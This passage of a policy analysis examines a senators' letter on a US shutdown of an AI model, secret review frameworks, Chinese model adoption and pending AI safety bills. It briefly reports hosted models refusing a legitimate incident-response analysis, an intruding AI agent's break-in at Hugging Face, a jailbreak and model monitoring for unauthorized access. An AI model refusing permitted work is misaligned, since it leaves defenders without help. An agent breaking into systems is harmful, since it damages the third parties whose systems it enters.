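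If the threshold were published, a developer might also keep a model's score just below it to avoid review. In a truly voluntary system the developer could decline review anyway, so officials have reason to worry about this gaming only if they expect the threshold to have consequences for companies that decline.

Some prominent critics accept that the tests may need to be secret. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". The 28 organisations also accept that officials may have to withhold some portions. The disagreement is over whether to publish the procedure, and the administration has not publicly explained how doing so would help an attacker.

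The fact that the framework is still evolving is a weaker reason not to publish it. Agencies often publish guidance and revise it later, and with a dated version a developer could at least see which terms applied when it submitted a model. Officials may fear that companies will hold them to early wording that turns out badly. But they were ready for companies to rely on the framework in August, and if the terms change, those companies could be relying on outdated wording and would be less likely to notice because the terms are unpublished.

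Unpublished rules are harder on smaller developers. Before such a company hands over its most valuable asset, it needs to know who may see the model, how the government will protect it and what officials may do with the results. People in the industry told Semafor that firms that have not been briefed may decline because they lack this information. The secrecy could therefore keep the government from seeing some of the models it wants to review.

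These companies also fear that customers will prefer larger competitors' models because those models seem to have government approval. There is no public evidence that this has happened, and officials say they do not approve models. But customers may assume otherwise after reading that the administration gave GPT-5.6 a green light. Smaller developers have never seen the rules, so they can't cite them to correct that assumption.

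The exclusion spares open-weight developers a month of review, which may help them catch up, but Nolan reports that even companies working with open weights are unsure whether they could submit a model. Officials told companies at the August 4 meeting that they might add open-weight models later, so a developer planning a release for the following year can't rely on the exclusion.

The choice of trusted partners matters even to companies that don't develop models, because early access to a strong model can be a competitive advantage. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration giving the Republican National Committee early access before an election and denying it to the Democrats. Nothing suggests that this has happened. But without published criteria, a rejected applicant cannot show that officials treated it unfairly.

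### What officials could publish

Officials could publish part of the framework and withhold the rest, much as an examining board publishes its syllabus but keeps the questions secret. They could withhold the test questions, the precise threshold and any weaknesses the tests reveal. They could publish how a developer asks for a decision, which office answers, how long it has, and what happens when the 30 days end. They could also publish the terms for protecting a company's model without describing the physical security of any particular building.

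The threshold for review is harder to publish, but officials could describe it in general terms, as OpenAI already does for its own risk scale. With a description such as "can attack well-defended systems without human help", most developers would know whether to expect a review, though some cases would remain doubtful. The description would reveal little that attackers don't already know.

Officials could also publish the criteria for trusted partners. A list of names might point thieves towards organisations that hold powerful unreleased models, so some partners would have reason to object to being listed. But the public already knew some of the companies with early access to Mythos. Officials could describe the kinds of organisation that qualify and let each partner decide whether to identify itself.

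Customers would also benefit from knowing, after a release, whether a model had been through the review and whether officials had asked for changes. Sharing this would not have to reveal a developer's launch plans or the details of a flaw. It would not guarantee that the model stayed available, so officials would also have to explain how the review relates to their export control powers. A one-page explanation would be enough, and it would probably be the most useful page in the framework for a company deciding whether to build on an American model.

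### Whether outside experts have a role

In their fourth question, the senators ask about a role for independent experts. The order lets agencies share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", so some outsiders may see results, but it does not give them a part in designing or running the tests. Agencies are free to hire outside specialists with security clearances, but none of the reported contents provides for this, and in September Axios' sources still did not know who would review the models.

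Six companies promised under the September accord to hire outside auditors, but those auditors don't fill this gap because their job is to check the companies, not the government's tests.

Independent researchers could at least examine the government's results if officials published them, but that became less likely in June, when officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The pause makes sense for findings that would help an attacker. It is much less clear why CAISI should withhold a general account of how it tested a model and how confident it was in the result.

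By November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News. Closer coordination might spare a developer from dealing with several offices at once, as OpenAI had to in June. But it also makes it harder for the testers to give the White House an unwelcome answer, and without published reports, outside experts can't check whether they did.

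## Whether restrictions push customers to Chinese models

In their ninth question, the senators ask whether the administration's actions could lead customers to adopt Chinese models, and their economic argument depends on the answer being yes.

Restrictions probably do push customers to Chinese models to some extent, but the two pieces of evidence in the letter do little to show it. One Chinese developer's shares doubled after the June 12 directive, but they had lost the whole gain by the day the senators wrote. Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model in July because of Anthropic's safeguards, not because the government had cut off access. Chinese models were already popular with developers months before the directive, and the public figures are too coarse to show how much the directive added to that popularity.

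### Zhipu's share price

The "entity-listed Chinese lab" whose stock roughly doubled is almost certainly Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, though the senators do not name it. Its shares trade in Hong Kong. In January 2025, the Commerce Department added Zhipu to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods or technology.

Zhipu closed at HK$1,097 on Friday, June 12, according to Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026). The Hong Kong market had closed about thirteen hours before Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic, so that price can serve as a baseline from before the letter. On June 24 the shares closed at HK$2,174, up 98%, according to The Next Web's *Zhipu weighs multibillion-dollar raise after 2,000% surge*. The senators' figure is therefore right for that date.

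But Zhipu also launched a new open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on June 13, the day after Anthropic switched off its models. Zhipu's shares peaked at HK$2,980 on June 22. *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (Feng, 2026) links the surge to the new model, which ranked second only to Fable 5 on a web development leaderboard. JPMorgan had raised its price target for Zhipu a week earlier, and Bank of America had started recommending the shares (Quartz, 2026).

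The shares were also unusually volatile. They had fallen 45% in the two weeks before June 12, as investors waited for a July date when early shareholders could start selling. Until then, only about 11.74 million shares could trade freely, according to *From scarcity to execution* on FT中文网, the Financial Times' Chinese site. That is about 5% of the company's Hong Kong shares, and when so few are for sale, moderate buying can move the price a long way.

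MiniMax, another Chinese developer listed in Hong Kong, offers a rough comparison. 凤凰网's *Anthropic被禁，智谱却涨疯了* (2026), published a week after the shutdown, reports that Zhipu's shares had risen 91% since then and MiniMax's only 25%. If investors had simply expected customers to leave American models for Chinese ones, MiniMax should have done better. JPMorgan's downgrade of MiniMax on the first trading day after the directive probably held its shares back, but the difference still suggests that much of Zhipu's gain came from news about Zhipu itself.

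The effects of the launch and the shutdown are hard to separate completely, because Zhipu used the shutdown to promote GLM-5.2. Zhipu said when it announced the model that cutting-edge intelligence should not "be withdrawn at any time". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told reporters that the market "immediately understood the opening" Anthropic had created.

The gain did not last. A week after the government lifted the controls, Zhipu closed at HK$1,610, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Shares Jump After Lockup Expiry as Investors Signal Support* (2026). On the morning of August 3, the date on the senators' letter, the shares were trading at HK$908, 17% below their price before the directive. That day's market report in a Hong Kong newspaper, 香港商報's *智譜港股早盤跌超10% 市值較歷史高點蒸發逾七成* (2026), attributes the fall to declining AI valuations worldwide, the end of the ban on sales by early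 shareholders, and competition from other Chinese developers. These causes have little to do with American policy, so the fall does not refute the senators, but their letter should have mentioned it along with the rise.

Sales are better evidence than share prices. Right after the shutdown, Zhipu's annual recurring revenue, which projects current subscriptions and usage over a year, grew from $1.0 billion in early July to $1.6 billion in August, according to Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026). But revenue had already roughly quadrupled between March and early July, and only the last few weeks of that period came after the directive. The comparable March figure for its online platform was 1.7 billion yuan, or about $250 million, according to 凤凰网's *智谱，单日市值涨超1600亿港元* (2026).

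Anthropic's revenue also kept growing. It reported annualized revenue of $47 billion in early June, and The Standard puts the figure above $65 billion by the end of July. In about two months, Anthropic added about thirty times as much revenue as Zhipu did between early July and August. Anthropic might have grown even faster without the shutdown, but any customer losses were too small to reduce its total revenue.

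The investment bank Jefferies doubted from the start that the shutdown would bring Chinese developers meaningful revenue. It argued that most companies use AI through a developer's own servers and do not run open-weight models themselves. That reasoning doesn't quite fit Zhipu, because a former Fable 5 customer could have sent requests to Zhipu's servers without running the model itself. Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) attributes 86.5% of the company's revenue in that period to its online platform.

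### Why Hugging Face used a Chinese model

The senators' other example comes from the July break-in. Hugging Face wanted AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruding agent. This meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code, which the American models it tried first would not process. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days.

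The senators are right that this happened, but Hugging Face's account does not support their suggestion that government pressure made the developers too cautious. The company does not mention the government and writes that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

The models that refused were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). Government pressure may have contributed to Fable 5's refusal, because the break-in began on July 9, about a week after the model returned with a stricter classifier. But a log full of attack code might well have triggered Fable 5's original safeguards too, and Opus also refused even though the directive never covered it. Determining whether the new classifier made the difference would require running Hugging Face's requests through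 the old safeguards.

Another possible connection is Mythos 5, which lacked Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards and so might have done the work, but only approved organisations could use it in early July. Nothing public suggests that Hugging Face asked for access. If it had, and the government had refused, the senators would have a much better example. Anthropic had also restricted its Mythos models on its own initiative since April.

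The case also doesn't fit the senators' warning about espionage very well. Hugging Face ran the model itself, so none of the attack data or stolen credentials left its systems, which the company considered an advantage over using an American model on someone else's servers. A downloaded Chinese model can still give censored or biased answers or write insecure code, but it does not have to send anything to China. The espionage risk is greater for a customer who uses a Chinese company's servers.

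David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, reached a conclusion close to the senators'. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that after the break-in he wrote on X that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models do without trouble, and that "we're only making ourselves less competitive". He was complaining about the developers' safeguards, but in June he had defended an order that led to a settlement making Fable 5's safeguards stricter.

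### Price and freedom to adapt

Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the senators have the main cause wrong. He told Gioino that "cost and fine-tunability are the drivers of Chinese AI adoption". Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on one's own data. A company that downloads a model's weights can adapt it to a particular job, which for many companies is easier than paying top prices for a closed model they don't need.

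Chinese models can cost much less than American ones. According to the consultancy Sinolytics, DeepSeek charges $0.28 per million tokens (word fragments) of output from its V4 Flash model, while Anthropic charges $25 for Claude Opus 4.8, about 89 times as much. The usual saving is smaller, because this compares a cheap model with an expensive one that can do harder work. Zhipu's subscription for programmers costs about a tenth as much as Anthropic's premium plans (Chang 2026, *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*).

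Leaders of DoorDash, the American food delivery company, have said they plan to divide its work this way, keeping the most sensitive tasks with an American provider and moving routine analysis to cheaper Chinese open-weight models. This supports Bresnick and is nearly the opposite of one of the senators' predictions, that customers will keep American models out of their most critical work. But DoorDash has less to fear from an order aimed at foreigners than a German hospital does, even though the June shutdown would have affected DoorDash too, so the hospital might divide its work differently.

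Bresnick does agree with the senators that unpredictability makes the problem worse. He said Trump's "helter-skelter approach" has a chilling effect on the American industry and helps China present itself as the responsible power that gives the world cheap, open models.

He also warned that China is unpredictable. He said there are early signs that Chinese officials are discussing whether to keep foreigners from using the country's most advanced models. A company that had built its software around those models could stop getting updates.

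This risk is real but milder than what happened to Fable 5's customers, who lost the model in an evening. If China stopped releasing weights, DoorDash could keep running the version it had already downloaded, though that version would slowly become outdated. A customer who uses a Chinese developer's servers lacks this protection, because Beijing could order the developer to cut off foreigners just as abruptly.

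### Usage before and after June

The most detailed public figures come from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among hundreds of models. *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) reports that Chinese models already accounted for 61% of its tokens in February 2026. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) reports that they still had more than half in April. On August 21, seven weeks after the government lifted the controls, Fortune (2026) put the Chinese share at more than 60%.

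The share was about the same before and after the shutdown. The sources may count differently, and Codesota includes only the nine largest vendors, so the comparison could miss a shift of several percentage points. But if the directive had caused a mass departure from American models on OpenRouter, the August figure should have been well above February's. The large shift came earlier, since American models had carried about 70% of the traffic a year before.

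The mid-July figure for American firms on OpenRouter fits the senators' argument better. Chinese models had reached a record 58% of those firms' tokens about two weeks after Fable 5 returned, and a firm that had tried a Chinese substitute in June might have kept it. However, Fortune attributes the record to price and performance, and a share that has been growing for a year will often set records. Weekly figures for those firms from May to July would show whether the growth sped up after June 12.

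Several American companies also moved away from flat-rate subscriptions around the same time, and Digital Today links the gap between American and Chinese models to that change. It reports that OpenRouter's total traffic rose from 44.6 trillion to 47.1 trillion tokens in the week ending June 15, but only the last three days of that week came after the directive. A programmer who switched to GLM-5.2 that month might have been responding to the directive or to a higher bill.

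OpenRouter is also an unusual part of the market because its users can change models easily and so respond quickly to price. Its figures leave out customers who buy directly from Anthropic, such as a bank with a long contract. Tokens are also a poor measure of spending. Codesota notes that premium vendors charge 10 to 30 times more per token, so even with a small share of the tokens, Anthropic can have a much larger share of the spending.

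Free offers distort the totals further. Sinolytics attributes a jump of about 150% in one week's volume to free access to two models, one from Tencent and one from the American company Nvidia. In August, Zhipu put a model on OpenRouter under the name Ox-Alpha without revealing its maker, and within a week it was the most used model there. Its users did not know it was Chinese, so they could not have chosen it for that reason to protect themselves from the US government.

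### Allies, customers and engineers

Some foreigners reacted to the shutdown as the senators had feared. Bruno Retailleau, a French politician, called it a "wake-up call" for Europe. The Next Web reports that companies and governments began to ask whether they wanted to rely on something Washington could switch off. It also quotes a professor at the business school IMD who describes the contest as "US versus the world".

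This is good evidence of worry, but not of a move to Chinese models. A European government that no longer trusts American models might pay for European ones, or spread its work over several countries' models. The senators allow for these alternatives as well as a move to Chinese models, but the effects on American security would be very different, since most of the dangers they list apply mainly to Chinese models.

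Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the directive, wanted Fable 5 back. It is only one company, but its response shows that a customer can be angry about an interruption and still prefer the American product. Anthropic's older models stayed available during the eighteen-day interruption, so customers who needed a substitute did not have to switch providers.

The directive could also have helped China by driving away staff. Peter Alexander, the managing director of Z-Ben Advisors, estimated that about 40% of AI engineers in the United States have Chinese origins. He warned of a "brain flight" to Chinese companies, according to Quartz. He gave that warning only three days after the directive, which did not cover the many engineers in this group who are citizens or permanent residents. Still, a career is a longer commitment than a software subscription, so even a short order could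 have a lasting effect on foreign engineers who fear another one.

### How close the Chinese models are

Customers can switch more easily if the alternative is nearly as good. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. For many routine tasks, that gap hardly matters. A company that was satisfied with the best American model in September could get about the same quality from a Chinese model in December and run it on its own machines.

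The gap seems to be larger in cybersecurity, the subject of the June restrictions. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated it at six to seven months. Progress is uneven, since Zhipu reports that its model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of finding software flaws but came third behind them on a test of exploiting them. If the overall estimate is right, restricting a new American model can keep some abilities out of general circulation for about half a year. That gives defenders useful time to repair their systems, but it is short compared with how long large companies keep their software.

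Restrictions might also slow Chinese developers down. On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, The Next Web, September 2026). If Chinese models are good partly because their makers can query American ones, tighter access could widen the gap between the two and make switching less attractive to customers, contrary to what the senators expect.

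Sources disagree about how much distillation explains China's progress in AI. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters cites an unnamed official who said Washington sees it as the main reason, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several.

### Hedging that usage figures would miss

The senators expect some companies to hedge by keeping a second model ready while they go on using the first. Hugging Face similarly advises defenders to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before they need it. A French company that downloaded GLM-5.2 in June in case of another shutdown would add almost nothing to Zhipu's revenue or OpenRouter's traffic. The flat shares on OpenRouter are therefore evidence against a mass departure in June, but weak evidence against hedging.

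Anthropic could answer part of the question from its own records, which show how many customers abroad used Fable 5 before June 12, how many came back after July 1, and whether those who returned used it less. It could compare them with customers in the United States, who lost the model for the same eighteen days but were not the target of the order. If a smaller share of the foreign customers returned, that would suggest that fear of another order mattered as well as the inconvenience of the outage. Someone would still have to ask the customers who did not return which models they use now.

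A company that wants protection from sudden shutdowns needs a model it can run itself, but that model does not have to be Chinese. Raschka estimates that in December the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the leading closed models and three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Bresnick argues that the United States should compete harder on openness and cost. Better American open-weight models would give customers worried about shutdowns an alternative to Chinese models, even if federal policy remained as unpredictable as it was in June.

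## Whether Congress should set the rules, and which rules

The five senators want Congress to make the government predictable, though better open-weight models would also help customers cope with a government whose actions they can't predict.

The senators are right that Congress has to act, though the best reason is narrower than the ones they give. If Lutnick had the power to restrict Fable 5, it came from a statute. An administration can promise not to use that power again, but it cannot bind the next one, and courts have little room to review its use. Even someone who wants no AI regulation therefore needs Congress to prevent a repeat of June 12. Most of the bills in Congress, however, are mainly about making developers safer. They would do less to stop officials from cutting off a model overnight, and none had become law by early December 2026.

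### What the different camps want

Like the senators, Anthropic wants a law that sets a fair process for blocking unsafe releases. A developer racing its competitors is badly placed to judge whether its own product is too dangerous to sell, and officials without a procedure may stop the wrong product. Such a law would address both problems. It would also suit Anthropic commercially, because its rivals would face the same rules.

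Twenty organisations and five individuals asked for more in a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They want the government to set binding safety standards and require independent audits. They also want models examined before developers use them internally, not just before release. The signatories include Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies as well as AI safety groups.

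The senators' best argument is that a power to block models is of little use if officials don't know when to use it. According to the letter, neither lawmakers nor the public have "any meaningful insight" into what the most advanced models can do. Regular audits could find a weakness, such as the one Amazon reported, before customers depended on the model, which might make emergency orders rarer. But the senators don't ask for any limits on officials, so Congress could meet all their demands without protecting a French company from another overnight shutdown.

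R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, worries mainly about how officials could use their power. It describes the June 12 directive as the mandatory approval system that Executive Order 14409 had disclaimed, "applied with even less process than the voluntary framework it replaced". It warns that any future administration could use the same tool against a company it found inconvenient, without having to show actual harm.

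R Street also objects on practical grounds. Inspectors can trace exported hardware by its serial numbers and visit the warehouse where it is stored, but a chatbot company has only a sign-up form, and users can hide their location with cheap software. The directive did not stop an American from asking Fable 5 a question and forwarding the answer abroad.

This is a strong argument against using export controls on chatbots, but a weaker one against a law written for AI models, which could suspend a model for everyone, regardless of nationality. The worry about abuse applies to both, because an official who must approve every release can delay a company he dislikes. Still, R Street wants frameworks that are "durable and predictable enough" for the rest of the world to build on American AI, which is close to what the senators want.

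### How the FRONTIER Act would have worked in June

The most detailed public plan for an emergency power is the FRONTIER Act. Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who had criticised OpenAI's limited release, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July, the month before the senators' letter. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party.

Under section 8, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes two kinds of order:

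- The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. He would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent. The order would expire after 45 days.
- A final order would require a written finding and would expire after 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding.

Either kind of order would have to state its basis, the restrictions, and the conditions for lifting them. The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to the federal district court in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order. Violating an order could cost a developer up to $10 million per violation per day.

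If this had been the law on June 12, Lutnick could still have suspended Fable 5 that evening. Customers might also have lost the model for just as long, because the controls were in force for eighteen days and a provisional order can last more than twice that. But Anthropic would have known what it had to do to get the order lifted, and it could have made Lutnick defend his evidence.

Lutnick would also have had to meet a more demanding standard. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. If the risk is that the model will help someone build a cyber weapon, that help must be "not otherwise publicly available". Anthropic found that eight other models could write the exploit code in Amazon's report, which would greatly weaken the case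 for an order based on that code. Officials could reply that the jailbreak gave users access to more dangerous abilities, but they would need evidence for that.

The bill matches the bipartisan House letter of June 18 more closely than it does the senators' letter. Obernolte signed the House letter with Sam Liccardo, Ted Lieu and one other member. Under section 8 and its definitions, the House members' questions about evidence, prior warning and comparable models would matter in future cases. The senators asked more about people outside the dispute, such as allied customers and cleared foreign employees, and the summary of section 8 includes no special protection for them.

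The bill also has a gap that could allow another directive like the one of June 12. Section 8 would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model "on imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds", but Lutnick's stated ground was diversion to foreign military intelligence. A later Secretary could argue that this is a different ground and send another "is informed" letter. To prevent that, Congress would have to explicitly bar the use of export controls to cut off access to a model, or require Section 8's procedure when they are used that way. The Remote Access Security Act could instead strengthen the Commerce Department's claim that it has the power to use export controls this way.

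Section 8 would also do little about requests like the one OpenAI received, because they involve no order to challenge. Congress could require officials to record and report such requests, which would partly answer the senators' seventh question.

### A civilian agency in charge

The FRONTIER Act would put a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, in charge of most of the system. The Under Secretary would have to invite public comments before making rules, which the NSA does not have to do for its classified threshold.

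The bill's thresholds are public. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places heavier duties on companies with more revenue and AI spending:

- All frontier developers would publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents.
- Large developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit.
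- Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to assess their models continually. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary.

A company could work out most of its duties from its financial and training records, which it can't do under the administration's unpublished framework. But training compute is a crude measure of danger, because a model below the threshold could be very good at hacking and one above it could be harmless.

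Civilian control doesn't guarantee independence either. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary and personally issue the emergency orders, so the official who restricted Fable 5 in June would have had even more authority over AI. The plan's protections are the hearing, the time limits and the courts.

### Why the September talks failed

By mid-September, several groups in Congress were trying to act in response to the Hugging Face break-in and public warnings from current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

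The most important group was in the Senate, where Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill. It would have required developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also have let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) recounts these terms from a Reuters report based on unnamed aides and others close to the talks.

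The negotiators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Until the negotiators decided who would run the tests, nobody could tell whether the promised court challenge would help much, because a judge would need to know whose results to trust.

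Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal wanted a vote on their own bill, which would set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. They wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). They focused on finding dangers, whereas the five senators had complained mostly about what officials did after they thought they had found one.

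In the House, Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran were promoting a bill that would require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This would meet officials' need to act quickly, but it would also give another department the power to cut off customers' access to a model.

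On September 16, ten House members, seven Democrats and three Republicans, asked their leaders to urgently advance legislation. They called the recent incidents "warning shots", as quoted in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. But Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the election. He said Congress should "not smother American innovation". President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

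On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that their talks had stalled. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

### The bills on the table in December

Democrats produced more ambitious plans after the election. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy outlined the SAFE AI Act (Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). They released a discussion draft in early December. Adam Schiff, one of the five senators who wrote the August letter, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3.

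All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The table compares them with the two earlier plans.

| Proposal | How the government could stop a model | Effect on state laws | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Commerce Secretary's order, on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Blocks new state duties on three subjects | In committee since July; Trahan has revised it |
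| Senate draft | Decision that a model is unsafe, open to challenge in federal court | Overrides state AI laws | No published agreement |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Leaves stronger laws in place | Summary released November 19 |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary blocks a model that seems unacceptably dangerous; models must meet government standards | Leaves stronger laws in place | Discussion draft |
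| MONITOR Act | Regulator withholds the approval a developer needs before release | Leaves stronger laws in place | Introduced December 3 |

Schiff had signed a letter complaining that officials were deciding who could use new models, but his MONITOR Act would require every advanced model to get approval before release. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect make the administration's current approach official.

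Schiff's two positions are compatible if he objected in June to the secrecy, not the control. By September 13, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he was calling for laws to put independent monitors inside AI companies. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) quotes Mark Kelly, another of the five, as saying in late November that the companies needed "safeguards and independent examiners". At least two signers had moved from asking how the government restricts models to asking it to supervise them more closely.

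Licensing would benefit a company in OpenAI's position because officials would have to approve or refuse GPT-5.6 under a legal standard, and OpenAI would know which office it was waiting for. But a slow regulator could delay a harmless model by doing nothing, so a licensing law would need a deadline for decisions and a rule for what happens when the regulator misses it.

Approval before release also wouldn't protect customers from a later suspension, just as Anthropic's testing with officials didn't protect Fable 5's customers in June. A licence would reassure a French company only if officials needed new evidence to withdraw it and normally had to give warning.

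The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any internal or external use, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent organisations for this work. The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how quickly a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, a description that seems to fit the Hugging Face break-in closely.

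Most of its measures, including most of the standards meant to guide developers, would take effect only after 18 months. The Commerce Secretary's new power to halt a model in an emergency would begin almost immediately. If Congress adopts this schedule, the hearing and appeal rules for emergency orders should take effect on the same day as the power to issue them.

### The dispute over state laws

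Disagreement over whether federal law should override state law is one of the main obstacles to a bill. The issue has little to do with the June shutdown, which was a federal decision.

The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from placing new duties on developers for transparency, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. It targeted state laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. States could still have regulated how people and businesses use AI, protected minors, and set rules for their own purchases. Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, argued for uniform standards over state-by-state rules in a statement published by Rep. Obernolte's office.

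A developer can fairly complain if it must write several versions of the same safety report. But if federal standards are weak, overriding state laws leaves the public less protected. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI opposed the bill's override of state laws and complained that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The organisations that wrote to the Senate in September wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed.

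The three latest bills follow that approach. It may have lost Trahan some Republican support, since Obernolte had not signed on to her revised bill in early December, although she said they were still talking. Maloy was the only Republican formally backing any of the three.

### The September accord

The administration's alternative is for companies to police themselves. On September 29, the day Cruz and Klobuchar acknowledged that their talks had stalled, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.

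*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies committed to four layers of checks on frontier models. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they access other systems without permission. An internal team and an independent outside auditor are each to check that this monitoring works, and a committee of independent board members is to oversee everyone involved.

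The accord has no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements, but Trump called it "morally binding". It mentions that laws or regulations may eventually make sense, but the companies' commitments do not depend on them. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump's leadership for companies "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

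The best argument for the accord is its speed. A White House task force has given the companies until December 31, 2026 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). If the companies meet these deadlines, outsiders will be checking their controls about three months after the signing. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act tomorrow, most of its requirements would not take effect for a year and a half.

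Voluntary commitments are easier to change than laws when auditors discover that a test doesn't work. But companies can also easily abandon them, and they don't cover developers that did not sign. Hiring an auditor by December 31 is a weak test of safety, because the auditor's access to unreleased models and freedom to publish unfavorable findings will matter much more than when it was hired.

The accord is most relevant to the senators' fourth question because it brings in independent evaluators, though not for the government's own tests. The January standards may help a little with the first question by showing which controls officials expect. In the seventh question, the senators ask for a record of officials' demands. The accord publicly records the companies' general promises, but not the changes that officials sought in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6.

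The other questions are about limits on the government, but the accord binds only companies, so Anthropic could follow every commitment and still receive another letter like the one of June 12. The commitments are more useful against incidents like the Hugging Face break-in.

### What the elections change

The November elections gave Democrats much more power to investigate than to legislate. They could hold as many as 56 Senate seats in the new Congress, according to a November 19 letter from Sen. Hickenlooper's office (2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even then Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need 67 Senate votes and two-thirds of the House to override him.

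Bills also expire at the end of each Congress. Unless Congress passes a bill in the last weeks of 2026, Schiff, Trahan and the others will have to reintroduce theirs in January. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off the subject until next year. But with a Republican Congress and a president opposed to regulation, a quick vote looked unlikely.

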